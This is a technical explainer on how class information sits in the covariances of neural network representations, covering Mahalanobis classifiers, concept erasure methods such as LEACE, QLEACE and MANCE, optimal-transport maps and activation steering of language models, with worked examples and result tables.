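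Latent vectors from a ReLU layer have no negative values, but Gaussian samples often do, so a drop in accuracy may reflect unrealistic samples instead of missing class information. It also helps to include samples with the right class means but a shared covariance, because otherwise you can't tell how much the class covariances contribute.

*Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) shows that comparing diagonal and full covariances can detect class information in the correlations between dimensions. On artificial data with five correlated dimensions and no separation between the classes, a Gaussian classifier that included correlations was about 80% accurate. Naive Bayes, which ignores correlations, performed the same as it had on data without them.

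With real latent vectors, comparing only shared and class-specific covariances, each diagonal or full, doesn't show whether correlations differ between classes. If the classes had different variances but the same correlations, a full class-specific covariance would still beat both a full shared one and a diagonal class-specific one. Testing whether the correlations differ requires another classifier, with class-specific variances and a single shared correlation matrix.

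### Results from trained networks

Goswami and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on some of the classes in a dataset, froze it, and added the remaining classes in batches. For each new class, they stored only the mean and covariance of its 512-dimensional latent vectors. They assigned each test image to the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance, and averaged the accuracy across the batches.

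The results below are for a network trained on half the classes, with the rest added in five batches. ImageNet-Subset contains 100 ImageNet classes.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 64.8% | 72.2% |
| Nearest class mean, after taking square roots | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Class-specific variances only | 66.9% | 74.1% |
| One shared full covariance | 68.8% | 75.8% |
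| Class-specific full covariances, no shrinkage | 36.2% | 65.6% |
| Same, with shrinkage | 62.8% | 67.3% |
| Same, with shrinkage, converted to correlations | 70.9% | 78.3% |

All versions below the first row take the square root of each latent dimension, which makes its distribution less skewed. Without this step, the best class-specific version reached 68.5% on ImageNet-Subset, worse than using the nearest mean. The latent vectors were therefore far enough from Gaussian to affect the conclusion.

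Without shrinkage, class-specific covariances hurt performance badly on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, fewer than the number of dimensions. They hurt it less on ImageNet-Subset, which has 1,300 images per class.

Converting the covariances to correlations also made a large difference. Goswami and colleagues leave out the log-determinant term of quadratic discriminant analysis, which corrects for how widely each class is spread. Without it, a widely spread class has a small Mahalanobis distance to almost every image, so images from other classes get assigned to it. Converting to correlations reduces this problem by giving every dimension the same variance, but it also discards any class information in the variances. They describe their rule as optimal for Gaussian classes, which is true only if all the covariance matrices have the same determinant.

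Class-specific covariances outperform a shared one by 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points. This suggests that the classes differ in their correlations, but the comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because the paper describes converting only the class-specific matrices to correlations.

How much Mahalanobis distance improved on the nearest mean also depended on which classes the network had learned. With a network trained on half of CIFAR-100's classes, the nearest mean worked very well for those 50, but Mahalanobis distance was far better for the other 50, which had larger and more uneven variances. This fits the earlier evidence that training a network to separate classes makes their means sufficient for classification, while unfamiliar classes keep more structure in their covariances.

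Pretrained vision transformers gave similar results. Using covariances raised accuracy from 83.7% to 85.7% on CIFAR-100, and from 55.7% to 63.7% on a set of images showing ImageNet classes in unusual styles. With a transformer whose pretraining data excluded ImageNet classes similar to those in CIFAR-100, using covariances improved final accuracy by about 10%.

In the same study, a linear classifier trained on Gaussian samples drawn from the stored means and covariances did much worse than the Mahalanobis rule, even with many samples per class. Both classifiers were based on the same class statistics, so the difference is probably due to the linear boundary.

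*Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024) reports that diagonal and full covariances gave comparable accuracy on six datasets, using 768-dimensional latent vectors from a pretrained transformer. At that size, a full covariance has about 295,000 distinct entries per class, and some classes had only about 20 examples, so the full version needed strong regularization. Adding a large enough multiple of the identity matrix makes any covariance nearly diagonal, so the two versions could perform alike even if the true correlations differed between classes.

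*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) computes separate covariances for planes and cats in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 images. Within each class, the spread along the line between the two class means differs significantly from the typical spread at right angles to it. This comparison doesn't show whether the two classes have different covariances.

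### When different covariances make classification harder

Covariance differences between classes can hinder a linear readout. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2023), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, study this using manifold capacity. A class's manifold is the set of latent vectors that its inputs produce. Suppose you put each class into one of two groups at random. The capacity is the largest number of classes per latent dimension for which a flat boundary can almost always separate the groups. If every class were a single randomly placed point, the capacity would be 2.

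Real classes take up space, which lowers the capacity. For spherical classes that each vary in a given number of directions, the capacity depends on one ratio:

ratio = radius × √(1 − λ) / (distance of class centres from zero × √(1 − ψ))

This assumes that points only have to be on the correct side of the boundary, however close to it. A smaller ratio means a higher capacity. λ measures how well the directions of variation match between classes, and ψ measures how similar the class centres are. Raising λ from 0 to 0.75 has the same effect as halving the radius of every class, and raising ψ by the same amount has the same effect as halving the distance of the centres from zero.

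A linear readout has far fewer directions to ignore if every class varies in the same directions than if each class varies in its own. So a difference in covariance that would help a quadratic readout can make the classes harder to separate with a linear one.

Wakhloo and colleagues tested their full formula, which isn't limited to spheres, on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet without labels. The formula accurately estimated the capacity they found by simulation, while an earlier approximation was much too high in the later layers. But capacity measures how easily a linear readout can separate classes, so these results don't show whether covariance alone would identify them.

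*Task-Relevant Covariance from Manifold Capacity Theory Improves Robustness in Deep Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chung, 2024) builds on manifold capacity theory to define a task-relevant class covariance, which identifies directions that help distinguish the classes. In simulations, rescaling latent vectors along these directions markedly improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. A ResNet18 with one added module based on this idea was competitive with much larger networks on CIFAR-10C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The directions are evidently useful, but that could be because the class means differ along them.

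### Does the network use pairs of dimensions?

A network can use a correlation between two dimensions only if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (Klute, Monsch and colleagues, 2026) measures this dependence with Taylor coefficients, which come from the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs. The cross-term for two inputs is the second derivative with respect to both, and the paper averages its absolute value over many examples.

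The method was tested on two Gaussian classes centred at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), with a variance of 1 in every dimension. A small network learned to distinguish the classes, first with no correlations and then with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5.

| Average size after training | No correlations | Correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order term, input 1 | 0.162 | 0.161 |
| Cross-term, inputs 1 and 2 | 0.072 | 0.181 |

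The cross-term more than doubled when the correlations differed, so the method detected the change. However, after 120 passes through the data, the cross-terms in the two cases were still similar (0.095 and 0.104), and the difference emerged only later in training.

But the cross-term is well above zero even without correlations. In that case, the best log-odds are x₁ + x₂, with no product of the inputs. The predicted probability is a curved function of the log-odds, and this curvature alone gives an average cross-term of about 0.065. Klute and colleagues instead attribute the value to a correlation that the difference in class means creates in the pooled data. Using derivatives of the log-odds would remove the curvature's contribution. For the best rule, the cross-term would be 0 without correlations and 1.33 with them.

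Klute and colleagues also applied the method to simulated particle collisions with 20 inputs and therefore 210 second-order terms. They recommend it for up to about 30 inputs. You could apply it to a latent vector by treating the rest of the network as the function to differentiate. However, a 512-dimensional vector would have 130,816 cross-terms, so you would need to choose which pairs to examine.

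ReLU networks are a bigger problem. ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except where they meet. Klute and colleagues explain that the only remaining curvature comes from the output layer. A ReLU network could respond strongly to a product of two dimensions, as the four-unit layer in the earlier example does, yet the derivatives of its log-odds would show no cross-term.

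Finite changes avoid this problem. You can increase two latent dimensions separately and then together, and check whether the joint change in the log-odds equals the sum of the separate changes. To test many dimensions at once, you can shuffle each dimension's values separately across the examples in a class, run the shuffled vectors through the remaining layers, and check whether the class's average log-odds change. Shuffling in the penultimate layer can't change this average, because the final layer is linear and shuffling preserves the mean. In an earlier layer, a change would show that the rest of the network responds to how the dimensions vary together.

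## Removing class information from a representation

Concept erasure means editing latent vectors so that a readout can no longer recover a chosen label from them. The label may be the class the network predicts or an attribute it should not use, such as the gender of a biography's subject.

Setting the most selective dimensions to zero removes little class information when that information is spread across many dimensions, and it also deletes whatever else those dimensions encode. In the earlier example, cats and dogs differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of 100 dimensions. Zeroing ten of them lowers the best accuracy from 84% to 83%, and zeroing half lowers it only to 76%.

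You could instead remove the direction of a linear probe's weights, but that can fail too. Take the example where dogs average 1 higher than cats on dimension 1, both classes have the same mean on dimension 2, and the two dimensions have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear readout is 80% accurate. After you project out the direction of its weights, a new linear readout is still 59% accurate. The weights point in the direction that best separates the classes, which here differs from the direction between the class means, so projecting it out leaves some of the mean difference.

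Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by training a probe, removing its direction, training another probe on what remains, and so on. *LEACE* tests INLP on vectors from the language model BERT, with a word's part of speech (18 categories) as the label. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear probe still did better than always guessing the most common category. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions.

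### How LEACE works

To block linear readouts, LEACE makes the smallest linear edit after which the class means are equal and so no latent dimension covaries with the label. It takes three steps:

1. Centre the latent vectors and whiten them, using their total covariance.
2. Find the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the label, and project them out.
3. Undo the whitening and add the overall mean back.

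As a formula:

edited x = x − W⁻¹ P W (x − overall mean)

W is the whitening matrix, and P is the projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the label. If W has no inverse, a pseudoinverse replaces W⁻¹. With k classes there are at most k − 1 such directions, which is why there are 17 dimensions for 18 parts of speech.

The original four cats and dogs have a total variance of 9 along the diagonal where both dimensions rise together and 1 along the other diagonal, so whitening shrinks the data along the first diagonal by a factor of 3.

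| Image | Original | Centred and whitened | After the projection | Edited vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| B (cat) | (2, 2) | (−0.33, −0.33) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| C (dog) | (4, 6) | (−0.33, 1.67) | (−1, 1) | (2, 4) |
| D (dog) | (6, 4) | (1.67, −0.33) | (1, −1) | (4, 2) |

Both classes now have a mean of (3, 3). The final layer from the first section, which uses only the sum of the two dimensions, gives every image a 50% probability of being a dog.

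The whitening made no difference here because the class means differ along one of the principal axes of the data, but it does matter in the example with a correlation of 0.8. With two classes, the formula simplifies to subtracting a multiple of the difference between the class means, and the best linear readout sets the multiple. In that example, LEACE leaves dimension 2 unchanged and replaces dimension 1 with its mean plus 0.8 times dimension 2's deviation from its own mean. This keeps the part of dimension 1 that can be predicted from dimension 2. The mean squared change is 0.61. Setting dimension 1 to its mean would also equalize the class means, but with a mean squared change of 1.25.

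LEACE makes the smallest edit that cancels the covariance between the vectors and the label. The change must covary with the label by the same amount as the vectors do, and any part of it unrelated to the label makes the edit larger without reducing the covariance. For a given variance, the best linear predictor of the label covaries most with the label, so the smallest change is a multiple of that predictor. This holds separately for every dimension and every weighted sum of dimensions, so LEACE is optimal for Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance and any other distance based on an inner product.

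The guarantee covers linear readouts on the distribution LEACE was fitted to. On new examples the class means match only approximately, because LEACE estimates them from a sample. The paper also notes that a second classifier may recover the label from the softmax probabilities of a multiclass linear classifier, because softmax is nonlinear.

### What LEACE leaves behind

After the edit, both cats sit exactly at the mean, while the dogs lie on either side of it. The squared difference between the two dimensions is 0 for the cats and 4 for the dogs, so a quadratic readout can still classify every image correctly.

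LEACE leaves the two classes with equal means and correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 unchanged, so the quadratic rule is still 79.5% accurate.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the equal-means theorem to readouts that can multiply up to N dimensions together. These readouts can't beat the best constant prediction if every such product has the same average in every class, and the converse holds for cross-entropy. For a quadratic readout, the classes therefore need equal means and equal covariances.

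Their method, QLEACE, moves each class to a common mean and a common covariance S. A vector x from a class with covariance Σ becomes:

edited x = A (x − class mean) + common mean, where A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) S Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2)

This gives a class the covariance S with the smallest average squared change, and QLEACE chooses S to minimize that change averaged over all the classes. If the classes share their eigenvectors, the common standard deviation in each direction is the average of the class standard deviations. With correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the standard deviations along the two diagonals are 1.34 and 0.45 for class A and the reverse for class B, so both become 0.89. QLEACE shrinks class A to two thirds of its width along one diagonal and doubles its width along the other, and does the opposite to class B. If both classes are Gaussian, they are then identical, and no readout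 can separate them.

### When erasure adds a trace of the label

Real latent vectors aren't Gaussian, and QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class. The transformation itself can give the label away.

Suppose a latent dimension can only be −1, 0 or 1. It is 0 for half of class A and seven eighths of class B, and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. The means are equal, the variances are 0.5 and 0.125, and the best possible readout is 69% accurate. To equalize the variances, QLEACE multiplies class A's values by 0.75 and class B's by 1.5. Every value of ±0.75 then belongs to class A and every value of ±1.5 to class B, so the best possible accuracy rises to 75%. A quadratic readout trained with cross-entropy would do no better than if it ignored the dimension, but a more flexible one could predict the label more accurately than before.

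Quirke and Belrose describe the same problem for images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so all the images lie inside a box, and QLEACE turns that box into a differently slanted one for each class. In practice, you also can't apply QLEACE to a new example without already knowing its label.

Their label-free approximation, ALF-QLEACE, avoids both problems by treating every example alike. It first applies LEACE. It then finds the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average class covariance, deletes that direction for all examples, recomputes the covariances and repeats. This can't inject label information, but it leaves some covariance differences in place, and deleting each direction also removes other information. A third approach edits the images directly by gradient descent until the class means and covariances nearly match. It produces an edited dataset but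 no transformation that can be applied to new examples.

Quirke and Belrose tested all of these on image datasets before training, to find out whether networks can still learn the classes without the simple statistics. They measured difficulty by description length, the area under the curve of validation loss against the amount of training data, so a higher number means slower learning. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with every pixel scaled to zero mean and unit variance:

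| Edit to the images | Fully connected network | LeNet | ConvNeXt V2 | Swin V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.14 | 5.62 | 5.09 | 8.18 |
| LEACE | 8.49 | 6.59 | 5.20 | 9.00 |
| ALF-QLEACE | 8.94 | 6.83 | 4.92 | 8.67 |
| Gradient descent | 10.02 | 8.71 | 5.37 | 9.29 |
| QLEACE | 11.41 | 8.68 | 1.67 | 9.08 |

For the fully connected network, removing mean differences made learning harder and removing covariance differences as well made it much harder, which fits the evidence that networks rely on both. QLEACE at first slowed ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, more than any other edit did. After about 16 passes through the data, though, the network's loss dropped abruptly, as if it had learned to use the class-specific distortion. Overall, it learned far faster from the QLEACE images than from the originals, an effect Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. The image transformer Swin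 V2 also ended with a lower loss on QLEACE images than on unedited ones, although its slow start kept the total description length high. Backfiring also occurred in all the two- and three-layer fully connected networks trained on another dataset, CIFARNet, so it isn't limited to sophisticated networks.

The label-free version slowed ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 little, if at all. Quirke and Belrose speculate that deleting high-variance directions acts like data augmentation, but a test of this, scaling the pixels first, gave ambiguous results. They conclude that the known quadratic methods are unreliable and that LEACE dependably slows learning. The claim about LEACE is less convincing for ConvNeXt V2 in this table, where LEACE added 0.11 with a reported uncertainty of 0.15.

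### MANCE: small steps near natural activations

Matching means and covariances still leaves higher-order structure for a neural probe. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, combine three kinds of erasure. The full version, MANCE++, works as follows:

1. Apply LEACE to equalize the class means.
2. Subtract one class's covariance matrix from the other's, take the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and project both directions out of every vector.
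3. Train a small neural probe to predict the label, then nudge each vector so that the probe loses its signal. Do this for 60 rounds, with a fresh probe every eight rounds.

The method is named manifold-aware concept erasure after the way it nudges activations. Avitan and colleagues assume that natural activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the latent space, and that leaving this surface damages other information. For each vector, they find its nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and the main directions in which those neighbours vary. They keep only the part of the nudge that lies along these directions, favour the directions with the most variation, and limit the nudge's length to a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

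The second step resembles the start of ALF-QLEACE. When two classes are equally common, each class's covariance differs from the average by half the difference between the two covariances, so both methods first delete the same direction. Avitan and colleagues call the step CovMatch, but it deletes directions instead of matching covariances. In the two-dimensional example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, it would delete the whole vector.

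The experiments covered 119 settings. Of these, 39 used text, pairing each of 13 language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) with each of three labels (sycophancy, the gender of a person in a biography, and the safety of a response). The other 80 used the image model CLIP and photographs of faces, with 40 attributes to erase and, for each, two sets of other attributes to preserve. Leakage is how much more accurate a newly trained neural probe is than always guessing the majority class. Damage is the fall in a probe's accuracy on control concepts, such as the person's profession when the label is gender.

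With damage limited to 5 percentage points, MANCE++ brought leakage to within half a point of zero in 34 of the 39 text settings. Obliviator, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, did so in 13. When Avitan and colleagues replaced the restricted nudges with unrestricted ones of similar average strength, the count fell from 34 to 11. That supports restricting the nudges, though the unrestricted version also used one global step size instead of adapting it to each vector.

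Erasure remains hard when the label correlates with a concept that should be preserved. In the face photographs, being male correlates at about −0.8 with wearing lipstick. When lipstick was among the five attributes to preserve, MANCE++ could not remove "male" within the 5-point limit. The probe's accuracy still exceeded the majority rate by 37 points, the same as after LEACE alone.

One option is to separate the concepts before erasing one of them. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures the interference between two concepts by erasing one with LEACE and computing what fraction of a probe's advantage over a constant prediction is lost for the other. If that advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the interference is 0.75. Training a transformation to reduce interference before erasure raised accuracy on the worst-performing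 group of examples by an average of 21.9 points, at comparable leakage.

### How much the covariance step contributes

Avitan and colleagues also ran the neural probe after each stage, which shows what the covariance step adds to LEACE. These are averages over the 13 language models:

| Label | Majority class | After LEACE | After the covariance step | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
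| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

Deleting two directions, out of the 896 to 5,376 in these models, removed slightly more than half of the leakage that LEACE had left. The effect was largest for sycophancy in Mistral 7B, where the probe's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 55.1%, the majority rate. LEACE had already equalized the class means, so most of the recoverable label information there depended on those two directions and on something other than a mean difference.

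This is some of the most direct evidence that trained networks can hold label information in their covariances, but the ablation doesn't fully isolate the role of covariance, because projecting out a direction removes everything along it, including skewness and other higher-order differences. Repeating the ablation with two random directions, and with the two directions of greatest total variance, would show how much the choice of eigenvectors matters.

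The probe can also miss label information that is present. For gender in Gemma-3 12B, it scored exactly the majority rate after LEACE but 60.6% after the covariance step. A projection can't create label information, so the information must have been there after LEACE. This probe had 128 hidden units and 200 training steps, compared with 512 units and 800 steps for the probes that guided the nudges. Some of the other scores at exactly the majority rate could also come from probes that failed to train.

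The step has a cost. LEACE alone kept damage within 1 point in 38 of the 39 text settings, and adding the covariance step reduced that to 30. Its benefit within the full method therefore depends on how much damage you accept:

| Damage limit | Erased without the covariance step | Erased with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 23 of 38 | 19 of 33 |
| 3 points | 25 of 39 | 32 of 37 |
| 5 points | 29 of 39 | 34 of 38 |
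| 10 points | 30 of 39 | 35 of 39 |

The second number in each cell is how many settings stayed within the limit. The step made little difference for the face photographs. Avitan and colleagues chose each method's best round by its results on the test set. This inflates the results of any method with 60 rounds to choose from, but it affects both columns equally.

The paper says that two eigenvectors are enough because the rest describe noise, and that keeping three or more removes no further leakage and starts to harm the control concepts. The table it cites for this compares different erasure methods but doesn't vary the number of eigenvectors, so it can't support the claim. The ablation doesn't support it either, because after the step the probe still exceeded the majority rate by 14.8 points for gender and 11.5 for safety, and the experiment doesn't show whether this came from the remaining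 covariance differences or from higher-order structure.

There is also no mathematical reason to stop at two directions. The difference between two covariance matrices can have as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are dimensions, although Avitan and colleagues argue that a binary label has two axes of asymmetry. In the earlier example with 100 pairs of dimensions, each with a correlation of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, all 200 eigenvalues have the same size. Deleting two of the corresponding directions leaves the best accuracy at about 84%.

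Ranking the eigenvectors by the absolute size of their eigenvalues can also pick the wrong ones. A direction with variances of 0.01 and 0.0001 in the two classes provides up to 47 nats of evidence per example, but its eigenvalue is only about 0.01. A direction with variances of 1 and 1.1 provides about 0.002 nats, but it would rank higher because its eigenvalue is 0.1.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible, that deleting more eigenvectors could do more harm than good, because the later ones are hard to estimate with 7,200 training examples and thousands of dimensions. To test this, you could repeat the step with 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 eigenvectors and compare each result with the one you get using eigenvectors computed from shuffled labels.

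### Unreadable or unused

Successful erasure can mean either that no probe can recover the label from the edited vectors or that the model's behaviour no longer depends on the label.

If the edited vectors contained no information about the label, later layers could get it only by another route, such as the vectors of neighbouring words. But an experiment can't confirm that no information remains, because it can't try every probe. *LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear readout of a label without destroying the vectors is intractable unless you know in detail how the data arose.

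Linear erasure guarantees only a limited amount about a model's behaviour. Erasing a label from the penultimate layer stops the final layer from predicting that label with lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction. If the erasure happens earlier, it can leave covariance differences that the remaining nonlinear layers still use.

The experiment with BERT and biographies shows how the two standards differ. After LEACE, linear probes could do no better than chance at predicting gender. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions from the same vectors fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognized their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited vectors widened the gap again to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalizes the average vectors of all men and all women, not of men and women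 within each profession. Because men and women have different mixes of professions, equal overall averages generally require unequal averages within professions.

A linear probe can also read a label that has little effect on a model's predictions. Erasing parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time changed predictions only mildly before layer 8 and most at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it had deleted 360 dimensions, so much of the damage may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

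The researchers then erased the label before every layer of several larger language models, to stop later layers from reconstructing it. In this procedure, which they called concept scrubbing, they fitted LEACE to the first layer, ran the edited vectors through that layer, fitted LEACE to the next, and so on, because each edit changes what later layers receive. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model relied heavily on the directions that LEACE removed. SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between dimensions, raised the loss to 3.24, which shows that damage to other information can easily be mistaken for dependence on a concept.

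LEACE may still have caused some of that damage. Removing part-of-speech information with it raised Pythia 12B's loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that predictor.

MANCE has so far met only a version of the first standard, because its 119 settings measure what probes can decode, not how the models behave. Its edited vectors have the same number of dimensions as the originals, so you could put them back into the language models and check whether, for example, sycophantic answers become less common.

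## Changing the class of a representation

Erasure makes a class unreadable, often by deleting directions. Changing the class is a different task, because the edited vector has to look like a member of the new class. Three possible edits copy progressively more of that class:

- Set one dimension to the new class's average.
- Add the difference between the two class means to the whole vector.
- Apply an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that matches both the mean and the covariance of the new class.

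The table shows the results of these edits on two earlier examples, as the share of edited vectors that the best rule assigns to the new class.

| Edit | Cats to dogs, with 100 small mean differences | Class A to class B, with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 20.5% |
| Set dimension 1 to the new class's mean | 16% | All on the boundary |
| Add the mean difference | 84% | 20.5% |
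| Match the mean and covariance | 84% | 79.5% |

Setting one dimension of a cat's representation to the dogs' average moves the cat's sum by about 0.2, but the gap between the classes is 20. Setting that dimension to 20 would move the sum far enough, but that value is nearly 20 standard deviations above the average dog's.

Adding the mean difference to the cats' representations gives them the same distribution as the dogs'. The best rule then classifies 84% of the edited cats as dogs, the same share as for real dogs. Adding twice the difference would raise this to 99.9%, but it would move the cats' mean past the dogs' mean by the full distance that originally separated them. In the correlation example, the mean difference is zero, so adding any multiple of it does nothing.

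### The least-distance map between two Gaussians

Optimal transport looks for the map that turns one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. If distance means average squared distance and both classes are Gaussian, the best map from class A to class B is:

edited x = μ_B + K (x − μ_A), where K = Σ_A^(−1/2) (Σ_A^(1/2) Σ_B Σ_A^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_A^(−1/2)

This is the QLEACE formula with class B's mean and covariance in place of the common ones. The average squared distance moved is the squared distance between the means plus the squared Bures distance between the covariances. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the covariances are equal, K is the identity matrix and the map just adds the difference between the means.

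With correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the variance along the (1, 1) direction has to fall from 1.8 to 0.2, and the variance along (1, −1) to rise from 0.2 to 1.8. The map therefore shrinks vectors by a factor of 3 along (1, 1) and stretches them by the same factor along (1, −1).

| Original vector | Probability of A | Edited vector | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.6) | 94% | (0.87, −0.33) | 22% |
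| (1, 1) | 99% | (0.33, 0.33) | 62% |

The point (1, 0.6) changes class, but (1, 1) doesn't, because it has no component along (1, −1) to stretch and so only moves towards the centre.

As a group, the edited vectors have exactly class B's distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that each one changes class. Of class A's vectors, 20.5% were already on B's side of the boundary, 59% cross it, and 20.5% stay on A's side. The ones that stay are those within about 6 degrees of the (1, 1) diagonal. At any given distance from the centre, these are the clearest members of class A.

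### Other maps with the same result

Flipping the sign of dimension 2 also turns class A's distribution into class B's. It sends (1, 1) to (1, −1) and moves every vector to the other side of the boundary. The 20.5% that started on B's side move to A's side, so the share on B's side afterwards is still 79.5%. The average squared change is 4, compared with 1.6 for the least-distance map.

More generally, you can whiten class A, apply any rotation or reflection, and then give the result class B's covariance, which is called colouring. In *Quantification of Differential Information using Matrix Pencil*, Bhagat and Joshi (2020) whiten images of one class using that class's principal components, then colour them using another class's. In the two-dimensional example, their recipe either flips the sign of one dimension or rotates everything by 90 degrees, depending on the arbitrary signs of the eigenvectors.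 They show one transformed image but don't report how often the method succeeds. They found that it generalized less well when there were fewer examples than dimensions.

So knowing both distributions doesn't tell you where an individual vector should go. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same point about language models and chooses among the possible paths by staying closest to a reference random process.

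To make each example change class, you can set the size of the edit separately for each one. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* to show how an image would have to change for a classifier to change its answer. They move the image's latent vector in a fixed direction until the classifier reaches a confidence the user has chosen, then decode the result into an image. The edit assumes that the classes share a covariance, which makes the classifier's score linear and the required distance easy to calculate. If the class means were also equal, the score would be the same for every vector, so moving in any direction would leave it unchanged.

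### Steering language models

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs, without changing its weights. The usual method adds the difference between the mean activations of two sets of examples, such as toxic and non-toxic text.

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) compare this mean shift with the map that also matches the covariance. They prove that if you edit only one class, adding the mean difference is the smallest affine edit that equalizes the class means. If the covariances must also be equal, the smallest affine edit is the Gaussian transport map, even if the activations aren't Gaussian. They prefer steering to erasure for toxicity, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text.

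In one experiment, they turned short biographies into vectors with three language models. A small neural network predicted the subject's gender with 96.8% accuracy, and they moved the vectors it labelled male towards the female distribution. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each person's profession from 28 options. The gap below is the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly.

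| Edit | BERT: gap, accuracy | GPT-2: gap, accuracy | Llama 2 7B: gap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155, 79.9% | 0.168, 67.6% | 0.143, 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137, 79.7% | 0.093, 67.0% | 0.133, 79.5% |
| Mean only | 0.141, 79.7% | 0.094, 67.0% | 0.139, 79.7% |
| Mean and covariance | 0.093, 78.5% | 0.070, 66.0% | 0.085, 78.3% |

Matching the covariance reduced the gap by a further 26–39% and lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. So the two groups' covariances differed in a way that affected the classifier. But the difference may not be in how the models represent gender, because the groups' different mixes of professions also affect their covariances.

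Singh and colleagues also found that after the mean-and-covariance map, about 52% of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is close to chance. The mean shift was less effective. They prove that the map makes the average squared distance between two vectors of the same class equal to the average between classes. This guarantee is limited because these averages depend only on the class means and total variances, so classes A and B in the correlation example already satisfy it without any editing.

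Editing the covariance as well as the mean didn't always help. In a test on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, Singh and colleagues varied how strongly dialect predicted sentiment in the training data. Both edits stopped the strength of this correlation from affecting the gap between dialects, and they worked about equally well.

In the toxicity experiment, they edited GPT-2 Large's last hidden state at each step of text generation whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and scored the continuations with an automated toxicity classifier.

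| Edit | Average score of the most toxic continuation | Share classified as toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Mean only | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| Mean and covariance | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |

Perplexity is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability, so the stronger effect came with somewhat less natural text. A larger mean shift might have produced a similar trade-off, so a fairer comparison would vary the size of the shift. DExperts, which uses additional trained models, did better on all three measures (0.21, 2% and 27.2).

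### Several mean shifts instead of a covariance

Later work has more often built on the covariance map or replaced it than repeated this comparison. *SAKE* (2025) uses the map to edit facts in a language model. For each fact, it fits the map between two sets of last-layer activations, then applies the map when a prompt concerns that fact.

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a toy experiment by Krasheninnikov and Krueger in which steering functions with more parameters could get better results but needed more data. Abdullaev and colleagues start from the theory of the Gaussian map but leave out the covariances in practice, because large covariance matrices are computationally demanding and noisy.

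Their method, CHaRS, divides each class into clusters and uses optimal transport to match the clusters of one class with those of the other. Each activation then moves by an average of the shifts between matched clusters, weighted toward the clusters nearest to it. They report more effective control than with a single shift. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) examines how much of what CHaRS does is still the ordinary mean difference, which it describes as a strong baseline.

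Shifts between clusters can achieve some of what a covariance map does, because differences between cluster means are part of a class's covariance. In the earlier example with four clusters, class 1 has clusters around (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and class 2 has clusters around (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The class means are equal, so shifting by the difference between them changes nothing. But if you pair the cluster around (0.5, 0.5) with the one around (0.5, −0.5), lowering dimension 2 by 1 moves the whole first cluster into class 2.

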